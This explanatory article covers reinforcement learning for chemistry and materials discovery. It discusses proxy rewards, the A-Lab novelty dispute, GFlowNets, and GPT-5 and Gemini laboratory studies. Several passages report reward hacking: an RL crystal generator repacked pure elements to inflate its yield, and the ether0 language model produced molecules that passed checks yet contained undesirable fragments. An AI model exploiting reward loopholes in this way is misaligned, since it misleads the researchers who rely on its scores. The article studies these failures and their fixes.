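The evidence available to the agent now gives good reason to suspect that a new product has formed. But it doesn't show what the product is, how further heating would affect it, or what reward to assign.

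### How optimization exploits a proxy

Since nobody can measure usefulness after every attempt, researchers train agents on a proxy reward, a substitute that is easier to measure. As with an inaccurate simulator, searching for the highest scores also favors candidates whose usefulness the proxy overestimates, even if the proxy is accurate on average.

Suppose that the quality of candidate materials follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy adds an independent error of the same size. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates will have a score of about 4.6, but a true quality of only about 2.3. The other half of its score is error. In general, the share of the score that is real is

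$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the true quality and $\sigma_e$ that of the error.

Rare large errors do more damage. If the proxy also gives each candidate a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false bonus of 10, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 candidates gets it. That candidate will almost certainly have the highest score, although its true quality is usually no better than average. A learning agent makes this worse because it then produces more candidates like it.

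Govindarajan and colleagues argue that learned predictors can be unreliable, citing two 2024 papers on language models that generate crystals. About 50% of the crystals were stable according to M3GNet, a machine-learned model, but only 11% were stable according to DFT. Part of this gap comes from different standards for stability. In the paper by Gruver and colleagues, the M3GNet figure includes crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the convex hull, while the DFT figure includes only those below it. M3GNet may therefore have been right about some of the crystals that did not meet the DFT standard.

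### A generator that repacked pure elements

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used RL to optimize such a proxy in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. They started with a model trained on known crystals and used RL to change which elements it chose. A machine-learned model called UMA estimated each crystal's energy. The benchmark measured the yield, the share of 2,500 generated crystals that were unique, new and at least nearly stable.

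An early version of the reward gave unlimited credit for low energy, and the policy moved towards combinations of elements with few known compounds. The convex hull is unreliable there because it consists of the lowest energies found so far. UMA also made large errors for these combinations and placed some crystals far below the hull.

In another version, the policy learned to pack atoms of a single element in unusual ways, such as magnesium in a face-centred cubic arrangement. Such a crystal has nearly the same energy as the element's normal form, and no reference crystal has the same packing, so the benchmark counted it as nearly stable and new. The yield rose from 13.4% to 37.6%, but 53.5% of the successes were pure elements. Without them, the yield was about 17.5%.

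Prakash and colleagues then added three rules:

- If a crystal has fewer than 12 known competitors near the hull, it has no effect on training, because its stability is too uncertain.
- If its energy is more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, it gets a score of −1, because UMA has probably made an error.
- A pure element also gets −1. Merely ignoring pure elements would have left the policy free to drift towards them.

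With these rules, the yield reached 45.5%, and only four of the 1,138 successes were pure elements. In a spot check, DFT and UMA agreed on 63 of 67 crystals. This is encouraging, but it does not update the 11% figure, which is the share of a generator's crystals that passed the DFT test.

The number of crystals that met the stricter standard of full stability did not increase, with eight among the 2,500 before training and seven afterwards. The reward may explain this. A crystal receives 1 point for being new and unique, and loses only 0.05 points if its energy is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. Making a nearly stable crystal fully stable therefore raised the reward very little.

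The team found each weakness only after the policy had exploited it.

### The A-Lab's 41 new compounds

The best-known dispute about automated discovery concerns a laboratory that made real samples, the A-Lab in Berkeley. In the original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

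The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that listed each compound as theoretical and predicted to be stable or very nearly so. For each target, machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the products and measured their X-ray diffraction patterns. If no recipe produced a sample with more than 50% of the target, another algorithm used the results, along with computed reaction energies, to choose further recipes. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in all.

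A diffraction pattern is a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how atoms are arranged in a crystal. To interpret the patterns, the software first used a neural network to propose which compounds were present. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, changing values such as the spacing of the atoms and the proportion of each compound.

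This second program was also an RL agent, trained with PPO. At each step it chose which numbers to adjust or reset to minimize the difference between the two patterns. RL was therefore used to help identify what was in the samples, but not to choose the recipes.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab paper on social media soon after it appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then examined the results in detail with several colleagues. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

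They looked at 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley team had made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In 36 of these cases, the team had reported that the target made up most of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

| Problem | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence of the predicted atomic order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
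| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how atoms share the positions in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, magnesium and nickel might alternate in a regular pattern, like the squares of a chessboard, while in a disordered one they occupy the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures because disorder is hard to include in DFT calculations, so it can list an ordered crystal as theoretical even if chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

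One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how a chemist can check this. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern did not contain it. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also form disordered mixtures, whose atomic spacing changes steadily with the proportions. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For a mixture with three magnesium atoms per nickel atom, it should be

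$$0.75 \times 4.214 + 0.25 \times 4.172 \approx 4.203$$

The A-Lab's own analysis also gave 4.203. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a well-known kind of mixture.

One of the claimed compounds contains tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost equally because their atoms differ by only one electron. The ordered and disordered versions of the compound therefore have nearly identical X-ray patterns, so even a perfect match would not show which one the robots had made.

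### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* adds that the new evidence supported the claim that the samples contained the right ingredients. That evidence could not answer the main objection, because an ordered crystal and its disordered version contain the same ingredients.

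In an *Author Correction* published in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had used "new" to mean new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the remaining 40 patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The new analysis confirmed 36 compounds and left four inconclusive, so the official result is now 36 out of 57. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 cases that Leeman and colleagues counted.

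Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, so a disordered crystal that chemists already knew can be a success. Leeman and colleagues would call it a rediscovery. The two groups could therefore agree about what was in a sample and still disagree about whether the experiment succeeded, so the correction does not mean that they agree on 36 discoveries.

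### What an agent would have learned from this analysis

Suppose an RL agent had chosen the A-Lab's recipes and received a reward of 1 whenever the software reported that the target made up more than 50% of a sample. The agent would have had no reason to make a purer sample, since 51% and 99% would have received the same reward. It would also have received the reward for every known compound that the software mistook for the target.

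The damage would have been greater if the agent could also choose its targets. Suppose a new compound earns the reward in 5% of attempts, and an ordered version of a known disordered compound earns it in 80%, because the disordered compound is easy to make and its pattern looks right. The agent would earn 16 times as much per attempt from the ordered versions. It could replace tin with zirconium, then with hafnium, and collect a reward each time for a "new" relative of Naples Yellow. Its success rate would rise throughout training, and researchers could not tell from the reward that anything was wrong.

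Speed would make this problem worse. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so an agent there could collect false rewards faster than people could check them.

A better reward would require the target to explain the pattern clearly better than any mixture of known compounds, including disordered ones. Leeman and colleagues recommend this kind of test for any claim of a new material. The 2026 reanalysis included part of this test by checking whether a known compound other than the target could explain the peaks. But if two crystals have almost the same pattern, the agent also needs a different kind of measurement, which makes each reward slower and more expensive to obtain.

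### Many good answers instead of one

Since any proxy can be wrong, a laboratory usually wants a varied list of candidates. Suppose each family of materials has a 30% chance of containing something that really works. If all the candidates come from one family, the chance of success is at most 30%. If they come from ten families whose chances are independent, the chance of success is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, assuming the tests find whatever works in each family.

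Standard RL does not reward variety. An MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time the agent is in a given state, so an agent can maximise its return by making one excellent crystal repeatedly.

One remedy is to include variety in the reward. In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Walsh (2025) combine scores for creativity, stability and diversity. Prakash and colleagues reduce the reward for repeated compositions and add a bonus for crystals that keep the whole batch varied. They also show that picking the best of many samples from the original model isn't enough, because it raised the share of nearly stable crystals from 27.2% to 65.6% but cut the share of new ones from 82.1% to 11.5%.

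Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, take a different approach. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced them in 2021 to build varied sets of molecules. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, as an RL agent does, but it aims to produce each finished object $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total reward of all possible objects. If three materials have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, an ideal RL agent always makes the first. An ideal GFlowNet makes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

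To do this, the network learns how much "flow" should pass through each unfinished object, like water through branching pipes. The flow into an unfinished object has to equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object has to equal its reward. Suppose the first choice is between an oxide, which can lead to the materials with rewards of 6 and 1, and a sulfide, which leads to the one with a reward of 3. The flow is then 7 through the oxide and 3 through the sulfide. The network chooses the oxide with probability 7/10 and then the best material with probability 6/7, so it produces that material with probability 6/10, which is the material's share of the total reward.

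Adding up the flows also corrects for objects the network can build in several ways. A molecule made of five different pieces can have up to 120 assembly orders. If an algorithm sampled each sequence of steps in proportion to the final reward, it could produce that molecule 120 times as often as an equally good one with only one possible order.

Bengio and colleagues found that their method produced more distinct high-scoring molecules than PPO did. But Tiapkin and colleagues later showed that RL can learn the same probabilities if it includes a bonus for randomness and a suitable correction to the rewards. So the important difference is whether an algorithm is designed to find one best answer or a distribution of good ones.

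Sampling in proportion to reward can produce mostly poor candidates when they far outnumber the good ones. Suppose ten materials have a reward of 10 each and 10,000 have a reward of 0.1. The good materials have a total reward of 100 and the poor ones 1,000, so only 9% of the samples will be good. If the reward is squared first, the totals become 1,000 and 100, and 91% will be good. Raising the reward to a higher power makes the samples better but less varied.

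A GFlowNet still depends on its proxy reward. If the A-Lab's analysis had supplied that reward, the network would have produced many different compounds that looked new but were already known.

### Simulated worlds with hidden laws

Some simulations test whether an agent can find out how an unfamiliar world works. DiscoveryWorld, which Jansen and colleagues released in 2024, has 120 tasks in eight scientific fields, set on a fictional planet. The agent has to form hypotheses, choose experiments and draw conclusions. It is scored on whether it completed the task, took the relevant steps and found the correct explanation. The last score can identify an agent that completed the task by luck. Language models from 2024 failed most of the harder tasks, but much stronger models have appeared since.

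The designers of DiscoveryWorld can write a marking scheme because they know the correct explanation, but a chemist who finds an unexpected product has no such scheme.

*ChemWorld* reports two tests in which a hidden law changes while the visible task stays the same. One changes the ratio of a product's concentration in an organic solvent to its concentration in water from $K$ to $K^{1.75}$. If $K$ is 4 and the volumes are equal, the share of the product in the organic solvent rises from 80% to about 92%. An agent that has memorised a two-extraction procedure might now need only one extraction, but nobody tells it that the law has changed.

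The other test swaps the hidden properties of the electrolytes in an electrochemical experiment without changing their labels, as if a supplier had put the wrong chemical in a bottle. An agent that relies on the labels will make poor choices until it detects the swap.

The developers ran both tests with three different random seeds, which gave six pairs of worlds. In each pair, they used the same fixed sequence of actions and the same random numbers, so only the hidden law could cause a difference. The results changed in the expected direction in all six pairs, which confirms that the software can isolate the effect of one law.

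No agent has yet had to cope with such a change. The fixed sequences did not respond to what happened, and the only agent the developers tested worked in a separate world whose laws stayed the same. The developers have not compared agents or checked the simulated chemistry against a real laboratory. Like ChemGymRL, the simulation can produce only substances that someone has defined in advance.

### Games with millions of goals

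Games can also have goals that change. In XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, software generates three-dimensional worlds and the games agents play in them. A goal might be to hold a yellow pyramid or to stand near a purple sphere, and a game can combine several such conditions. The final agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks and could play some games they had never seen.

XLand can generate so many goals because its software can check every one of them. The software tracks where each object is and computes at each moment whether the goal's conditions hold. Researchers could generate chemistry goals in the same way by asking an agent for different named compounds or band gaps, but they could not do this for "something new and useful" without first writing a test for it.

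Some game tasks also lack such a test. In BASALT, a Minecraft competition that also began in 2021, agents had to do things like build a house in the style of the local village. The game gave no reward for this, so people watched recordings and judged which agent had done better. This is closer to how scientists judge a discovery, but a judge of a Minecraft house can see all the relevant evidence in a few minutes. Specialists took months to examine the A-Lab's diffraction patterns, and the correction came more than two years after the original claim.

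## Does starting from a language model remove these difficulties?

An agent that begins with random actions has to discover by accident that shaking a mixture with water removes salt. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Because that text includes chemistry papers, textbooks and patents, the model can suggest a sensible extraction before it has tried one.

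This can greatly shorten a search. Suppose published procedures settle four of the six steps in the combination lock described earlier. With 40 options for each of the other two, only 1,600 combinations remain, and a robot that needs an hour per attempt can try them all in about 67 days instead of hundreds of thousands of years. But if one of those four steps is wrong for this laboratory's equipment, the robot will never open the lock, because it varies only the other two.

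### Two ways to learn from an experiment

The simpler way for a language model to learn from an experiment is through its prompt, the text it receives. Someone adds the latest results to the prompt and asks for the next experiment. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. Two early systems, Coscientist and ChemCrow, work this way. *ChemWorld* mentions them for linking language models to chemistry tools and automated laboratories.

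The alternative is to turn each result into a reward and use an RL algorithm to change the model's weights. The change lasts and may help with other tasks, but RL makes it in small steps and needs many attempts. A result in the prompt can change the next proposal, but it only affects proposals made while it is there.

OpenAI ran two laboratory studies with GPT-5, its main model of 2025, and put the experimental results in the prompt. The studies therefore test how well a language model can plan experiments, but they provide little evidence about whether RL would work with so few results.

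### Forty-four reactions

The first study, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, was on molecular cloning. Biologists insert a piece of DNA into a small ring of DNA called a plasmid and get bacteria to copy it. Enzymes first join the pieces of DNA, a step called assembly. The bacteria then take up the finished ring, a step called transformation. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to get more correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

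For assembly, GPT-5 proposed 44 reactions over five rounds, with 8 to 10 in each. Scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies and put the best results into the next prompt. They gave the model no advice apart from clarifying questions. For transformation, they tried 13 of the model's protocols in a single round and kept the best.

The best assembly reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard commercial one, and the best transformation protocol was 36 times as efficient as the standard. Together they gave a 79-fold improvement, which held up in three independent repeats. Most of the gain therefore came from transformation, the step with no feedback between rounds. The winning protocol simply concentrated the bacteria by spinning them down, removing half the liquid and mixing them again, all at 4 °C. These results are good evidence that GPT-5 had useful ideas, but they only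 weakly suggest that it learned from experiments.

The assembly result shows that a language model can also add new ingredients to the list being considered, which none of the agents in ChemGymRL or AlphaFlow could do. GPT-5 added two proteins: gp32, which untangles the loose ends of the DNA, and RecA, which helps matching ends pair up. Either protein alone made the reaction less efficient than the standard one, so an algorithm that tried one new ingredient at a time would have rejected both. Bayesian optimization could have tested them together, but only if someone had already put both on the list.

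GPT-5 had no special protection against noisy rewards, though. The scientists measured each reaction only once in the first screen, and when they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI suspects that small differences in the condition of the bacteria or the handling of the DNA caused this. Because of one lucky result, a whole family of similar reactions could advance to later rounds. The fixed prompts also kept the model generating new ideas when refining the good ones might have worked better.

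The team also had a robot repeat one of the improved protocols. The robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as the human scientists, but its improvement over the standard method was nearly the same, at 2.13-fold compared with their 2.39-fold. A robot with low yields can evidently still supply a useful reward if it lowers the baseline's yield by about the same proportion.

### Thirty-six thousand reactions

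The second study used far more experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open cells, an energy source, salts and other ingredients, and the best amount of each depends on the amounts of the others. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds.

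In each round, GPT-5 designed the experiments, software checked that the robots could physically carry them out, and the results went back to the model. The protein ended up costing 40% less to produce than the best earlier result, and the cost of the reagents alone fell by 57%. People still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents. The team tested only one cell-free system and one protein, a green fluorescent one that is easy to measure.

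GPT-5 reached this result three rounds and two months after it gained access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. Many of its proposals beat the previous best as soon as it had these tools. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the literature and better data analysis, and some from the earlier experiments. Without a parallel run that lacked the tools, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

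The study also ran 36,000 reactions, 30 times as many as the 1,200 recipes tested in the catalyst search described earlier. Its baseline was the best published result, so we don't know how well Bayesian optimization would have done with the same number of reactions. I suspect it would have done quite well, because the task was to choose amounts, which suits that method.

### Semiconductors at the first attempt

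The most striking evidence that published knowledge can replace trial and error comes from a laboratory at Duke University, which worked with Google on Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating agents based on Gemini models. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes. The researchers then grew single-layer films of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, each at the first attempt.

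Haozhe Wang, who leads the Duke group, says his students had expected to spend months on this. He explains in 孙's interview *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (2026) that many published recipes work only with a particular furnace, its modifications and the habits of the people who use it. His team therefore gave the model details of their own equipment along with the papers.

Wenbin Kang of City University of Hong Kong, who commented on the work for the same article, contrasts it with Bayesian optimization, which needs experiments to find a good recipe. If the result holds up, Kang expects the two approaches to differ in efficiency by orders of magnitude. Three successes are encouraging, but a method that works half the time would also succeed three times in a row with a probability of one in eight. A stronger test would compare the model's recipes with an experienced grower's first attempts on the same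 furnace.

A harder task took longer. The group wanted to make an MXene, a layered material of titanium and carbon, without using titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with moist air. The system suggested hexachloroethane, a fairly stable powder, and generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw the signal they were looking for. The product has layers and resembles the intended crystal, but they have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

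The contrast makes sense because many groups have published ways to grow the three semiconductors, so the model mainly had to adapt known recipes, whereas the MXene route was new to the laboratory. Wang doesn't call the process a fully closed loop, because people remained essential. The same project included computer-science work, where the system could test its ideas by running code. TechFeed notes that this work was fully autonomous and that people led the materials synthesis.

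### Agents that operate instruments

Long procedures are becoming easier too. A language model doesn't need to learn the order of ordinary laboratory steps from a reward at the end, and it can write down a plan and revise it. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) distinguishes complete autonomous platforms from projects that add an agent to an existing instrument, and there are recent examples of both.

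In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026), an agent received brief instructions for measuring how electricity flows through several MoS₂ devices at very low temperatures. It planned the measurements, ran the instruments over several days, analysed the data and wrote a report. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that an agent at Northeastern University sets up and runs X-ray experiments and can change its approach along the way.

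Princeton's Qumus also makes the samples. Given a scientific goal in ordinary language, it builds and examines devices made from sheets a few atoms thick. Scripps AI Enablement's *Qumus* lists raw materials and electricity as the only things people have to supply. In December, 北京日报's *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”* (2026) reported that an AI-driven robot in China had stacked sheets of graphene at the precise angle that makes them superconducting. The report doesn't mention a language model, so the robot may have relied on a more specialised system.

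These systems show that an agent can complete a long laboratory procedure without first failing at it thousands of times. But they don't solve credit assignment, because a language model can suggest which step spoiled a synthesis, but someone still has to measure the intermediates to find out. Mistakes also matter less when measuring a finished device than in a synthesis, since the agent can usually repeat the measurement.

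### What the literature doesn't contain

A language model can keep the whole history of an experiment in its prompt, whereas AlphaFlow's agent saw only the last four injections. This helps when the agent can infer the hidden state from what it has already done, but not when the important fact is missing from both the prompt and the literature. For example, the outcomes with the furnaces at Duke and the bacteria in the cloning study depended on details that a paper may not record. Language models can also misjudge when they have seen enough. In ChemDeduce, the stronger models mostly went wrong by naming a substance too early.

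Better proposals save time by reducing the number of rounds of testing, not by shortening each round. A round of cloning took one or two days no matter who designed it. The saving is largest where other people have already published most of the answer.

A language model only partly removes the difficulty of open-ended goals. It can suggest a goal that nobody wrote into a reward function and explain why an unexpected product might matter, but someone then has to check the suggestion. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders and policymakers. The researchers in both GPT-5 studies avoided this difficulty by choosing a number to improve.

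*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds "narrow higher-autonomy islands" in chemistry and materials science. Agents do best in these areas, which most resemble games because the possible designs are limited, the actions follow fixed protocols and the results are measurable.

### Rewards that a program can check

The studies so far left the weights alone. In mathematics and programming, much of the recent progress of language models has come from changing them, through RL with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

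$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing, which is the problem of sparse rewards.

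Pretraining eases this problem by making some correct answers likely from the start. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer. That rate is workable when a program can check thousands of answers a minute, but very poor when a laboratory needs hours to test each one.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A computer can check a mathematical result or a program at negligible cost, often as soon as the model produces it, whereas a biomedical experiment is slow and expensive and usually settles only part of the question. Like Atari games, code and proofs also have exact scores, harmless failures and instant resets.

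Researchers who want to train models for chemistry have therefore looked for rewards that don't require a new experiment. Some agents test their designs against a simulator or a learned model, as *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes. Others train on questions with known answers.

### Chemistry questions with known answers

ether0 is a language model with 24 billion parameters from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained it by RL on 640,730 questions whose answers are molecules or reactions. The questions fall into three groups according to how the reward works:

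| Questions | What decides the reward | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structures, names, formulas and reaction products | A program that inspects the molecule | about two thirds |
| Changing a molecule's solubility, or proposing a way to make it | A learned model, plus further checks | about 29% |
| Toxicity, scent, acidity and other measured properties | The recorded result, as multiple choice | about 2.5% |

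The program can check some answers exactly, for example by counting atoms when the question asks for a molecule with a particular formula. The third group is the closest to what a laboratory measures, but it is by far the smallest. The model also has to choose from a list in that group, because nobody can look up the toxicity of an untested molecule.

Narayanan and colleagues first gave the model 14,021 worked examples, written by another language model, so that it would sometimes succeed. Even so, up to 90% of the groups in a batch had identical rewards, and the model learned nothing from them. One published remedy is to discard such groups and draw new questions, which at 90% would take about ten times as many attempts. To use fewer attempts, they stored questions that the model had recently got right only some of the time and drew part of each batch from this store.

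They then trained seven specialist models, used their correct answers to train a single general model, and finished with RL on all the tasks together. The RL stage alone took four days on 384 graphics processors. ether0 designed molecules better than human experts and the leading general models of the time. This is strong evidence that RL can improve chemical reasoning when checking answers takes little time or money.

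The rewards had loopholes, as proxies often do. A program that counts atoms will accept any molecule with the right number, including one a chemist would reject. On some open-ended tasks, the model produced molecules that satisfied the question but contained undesirable fragments. The team removed such answers from the training examples and later added a bonus for better molecules.

### A learned model as the judge

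Many questions in biology have no exact check. The language model *rbio1* was trained with approximate checks instead. These came from established biological knowledge and from the predictions of biological world models, which learn from existing data to predict how cells will behave. *rbio1* achieved the best score on PerturbQA, a test of predicting the effects of altering a gene, and its training required no new experiments.

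Such a judge can give a graded reward. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that switching off one gene will reduce the activity of another. It could give a reward of 0.8 for the answer "yes" and 0.2 for "no". To maximise its reward, the language model should always answer "yes", even though the judge's own estimate implies that this answer will be wrong a fifth of the time. The language model can still become useful by combining what several judges have learned with its own general knowledge, but it cannot learn from the reward where the judges are mistaken.

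Judges are especially risky when good answers are rare. Suppose that 1% of proposed molecules work, and that a judge recognises all of these but also accepts 2% of the failures. Out of 10,000 proposals, it will correctly reward 100 and wrongly reward 198. About two thirds of the rewards are false, although the judge is right 98% of the time. This is less of a problem for PerturbQA, where the task is prediction, than for a search for unusual molecules.

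### Rewards for evidence along the way

Another approach is to reward the model before it reaches a conclusion. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SciDisco, which trains language models to test hypotheses on existing scientific datasets. Each task has a hidden map of the evidence that a sound analysis should produce through steps such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions. The map also records which steps must come before others.

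The model writes a piece of code at each turn, and a program checks whether the output supplies the next piece of evidence. If a task needs $N$ pieces, each one earns

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

and so does submitting the conclusion once all of them are in place. With four pieces of evidence, every successful turn earns 0.2. Repeated work earns nothing, and neither does a turn that squeezes several analyses into one.

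The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task turn by turn. If only one of four attempts makes progress on the third turn and earns a reward of 0.2, the average reward for that turn is 0.05. The successful turn gets an advantage of $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$, and the others get −0.05. Ordinary GRPO, like REINFORCE, would give every turn in an attempt the same credit. SciDisco's 14-billion-parameter model set new records on tests of hypothesis-driven data analysis.

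Its reward is the change in a potential, defined as the fraction of the map completed so far. This resembles the shaping method of Ng and colleagues, except that the agent keeps the partial credit if it never finishes. That is reasonable for data analysis, where a careful but unfinished study has some value.

The method would be harder to use for a new synthesis. SciDisco's software first runs a reference analysis and accepts the task only if that analysis works, so the environment already contains one route to the answer. A valid step that matches nothing on the map earns no reward. Someone who could draw such a map for an unknown material would already know how to make the material. The method would suit routine laboratory work better, since a chemist can list in advance the evidence needed to show that a product is pure.

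### The laboratory as the reward

Two American companies want to use the results of physical experiments as the reward. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced its plan in September 2025. Its models would propose experiments, automated laboratories would run them, and the outcomes would serve as the training signal, with the physical world replacing the game as the training environment. One of its first goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than today's. Lila Sciences, which the investment firm Flagship Pioneering founded, described a similar plan in 2025 for biology, chemistry and materials, using what it calls AI Science Factories.

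These are the companies' stated plans. None of the language-model studies above tests the idea, because they either put experimental results in the prompt or trained on rewards calculated by a computer. AlphaFlow did train on rewards from physical experiments, but with small networks and for a single process.

There is a good argument for the plan. A physical test doesn't share the errors of a simulator or a learned judge, so an agent can't earn a high reward merely by finding a molecule that the software overestimates. The laboratory would also record failed experiments, which journals seldom publish and which are therefore rare in language models' training data.

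GRPO suits some laboratory equipment fairly well. A plate with hundreds of small wells can test a whole group of proposals side by side, using the same reagents on the same day. If the instrument reads every well 10% too low, the advantages don't change, because the formula subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread. The clumsy robot could still rank the cloning protocols for the same reason. But random differences between wells can still distort the advantages, as can any fault that affects some recipes more than others.

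The main argument against using real experiments as rewards is the number required. Eight attempts at each of ether0's questions would require about 5.1 million tests, roughly 140 times the number of reactions in the Ginkgo study. A company would need far fewer if it first trained its model on rewards that don't require experiments and used real experiments only for the last stage. MatInvent, which started from a good crystal generator, needed about 1,000 evaluations for a typical target. At the catalyst machine's speed of 2.5 hours per experiment, that many experiments would take 104 days, which would be manageable for a well-funded company. So the plan looks feasible for narrow problems with quick tests, but much less so for general training across chemistry.

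A reward from a physical experiment also depends on an instrument and the software that interprets its data. The A-Lab made real samples, but chemists still spent two years disputing which of them were new.

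## Are the chemistry benchmarks in fact harder than games?

The A-Lab dispute shows how hard real laboratory work can be. But much of the RL research on chemistry uses simulators, which contain only the difficulties their designers put in. As published, these simulators are not clearly harder than games, and StarCraft II has more of the difficult properties of laboratory work than ChemGymRL does.

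### Six benchmarks compared

The grid world in this table is the three-by-three board from the beginning, on which the agent has four moves to reach the far corner.

| | Sparse reward | Dependent steps | Hidden state | Priced measurement | Limited trials | Open outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | Some games | Some games | Slightly | No | Only in Atari 100k | No |
| Grid world | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
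| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ChemGymRL | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| CrystalGym | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| ChemWorld | Depends on the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Several of these entries are debatable. Rewards are frequent in Breakout and very rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so no single entry in the first column fits Atari. ChemGymRL gives its reward only at the end of an episode, but nearly every episode at the reaction bench earns some reward. In CrystalGym, good results are rare for band gap but not for density. ChemWorld's users choose how to score a task, so they decide how sparse the reward is.

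Some Atari games have long chains of dependent steps, such as fetching a key for a distant door, and others have hardly any. On the small board, the agent can take back a wrong move, but it then has too few moves left to reach the corner. In CrystalGym, the atoms jointly determine the result, but no choice limits which elements the agent can use at later sites, so it could just as well choose all the atoms at once. Govindarajan and colleagues describe the step-by-step process as synthetic.

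An Atari agent can recover most of the information missing from a single frame by looking at the last four. An agent at ChemGymRL's extraction bench is missing more, since it can't see the dissolved substances. But the algorithms in *ChemGymRL* treated each observation as the full state, and PPO still beat the heuristic on that bench, so the missing information was evidently not a serious obstacle.

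Scouting in StarCraft II takes time and resources, but the player sees the current screen without using either. CrystalGym's DFT calculations are slow, but the agent can't skip any of them, so it makes no decisions about measuring. The benchmark sets no maximum number of attempts, although the slow calculations limit the number in practice. ChemWorld limits the resources for each experiment, but a researcher can restart the experiment from exactly the same state as often as they like.

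None of the six has open outcomes. ChemWorld's hidden laws can change, but someone has still defined every substance and written the scoring rule.

ChemGymRL has none of the last three properties. Its developers wanted agents to train without the costs and dangers of a real laboratory, so it can't test how well an agent copes with them.

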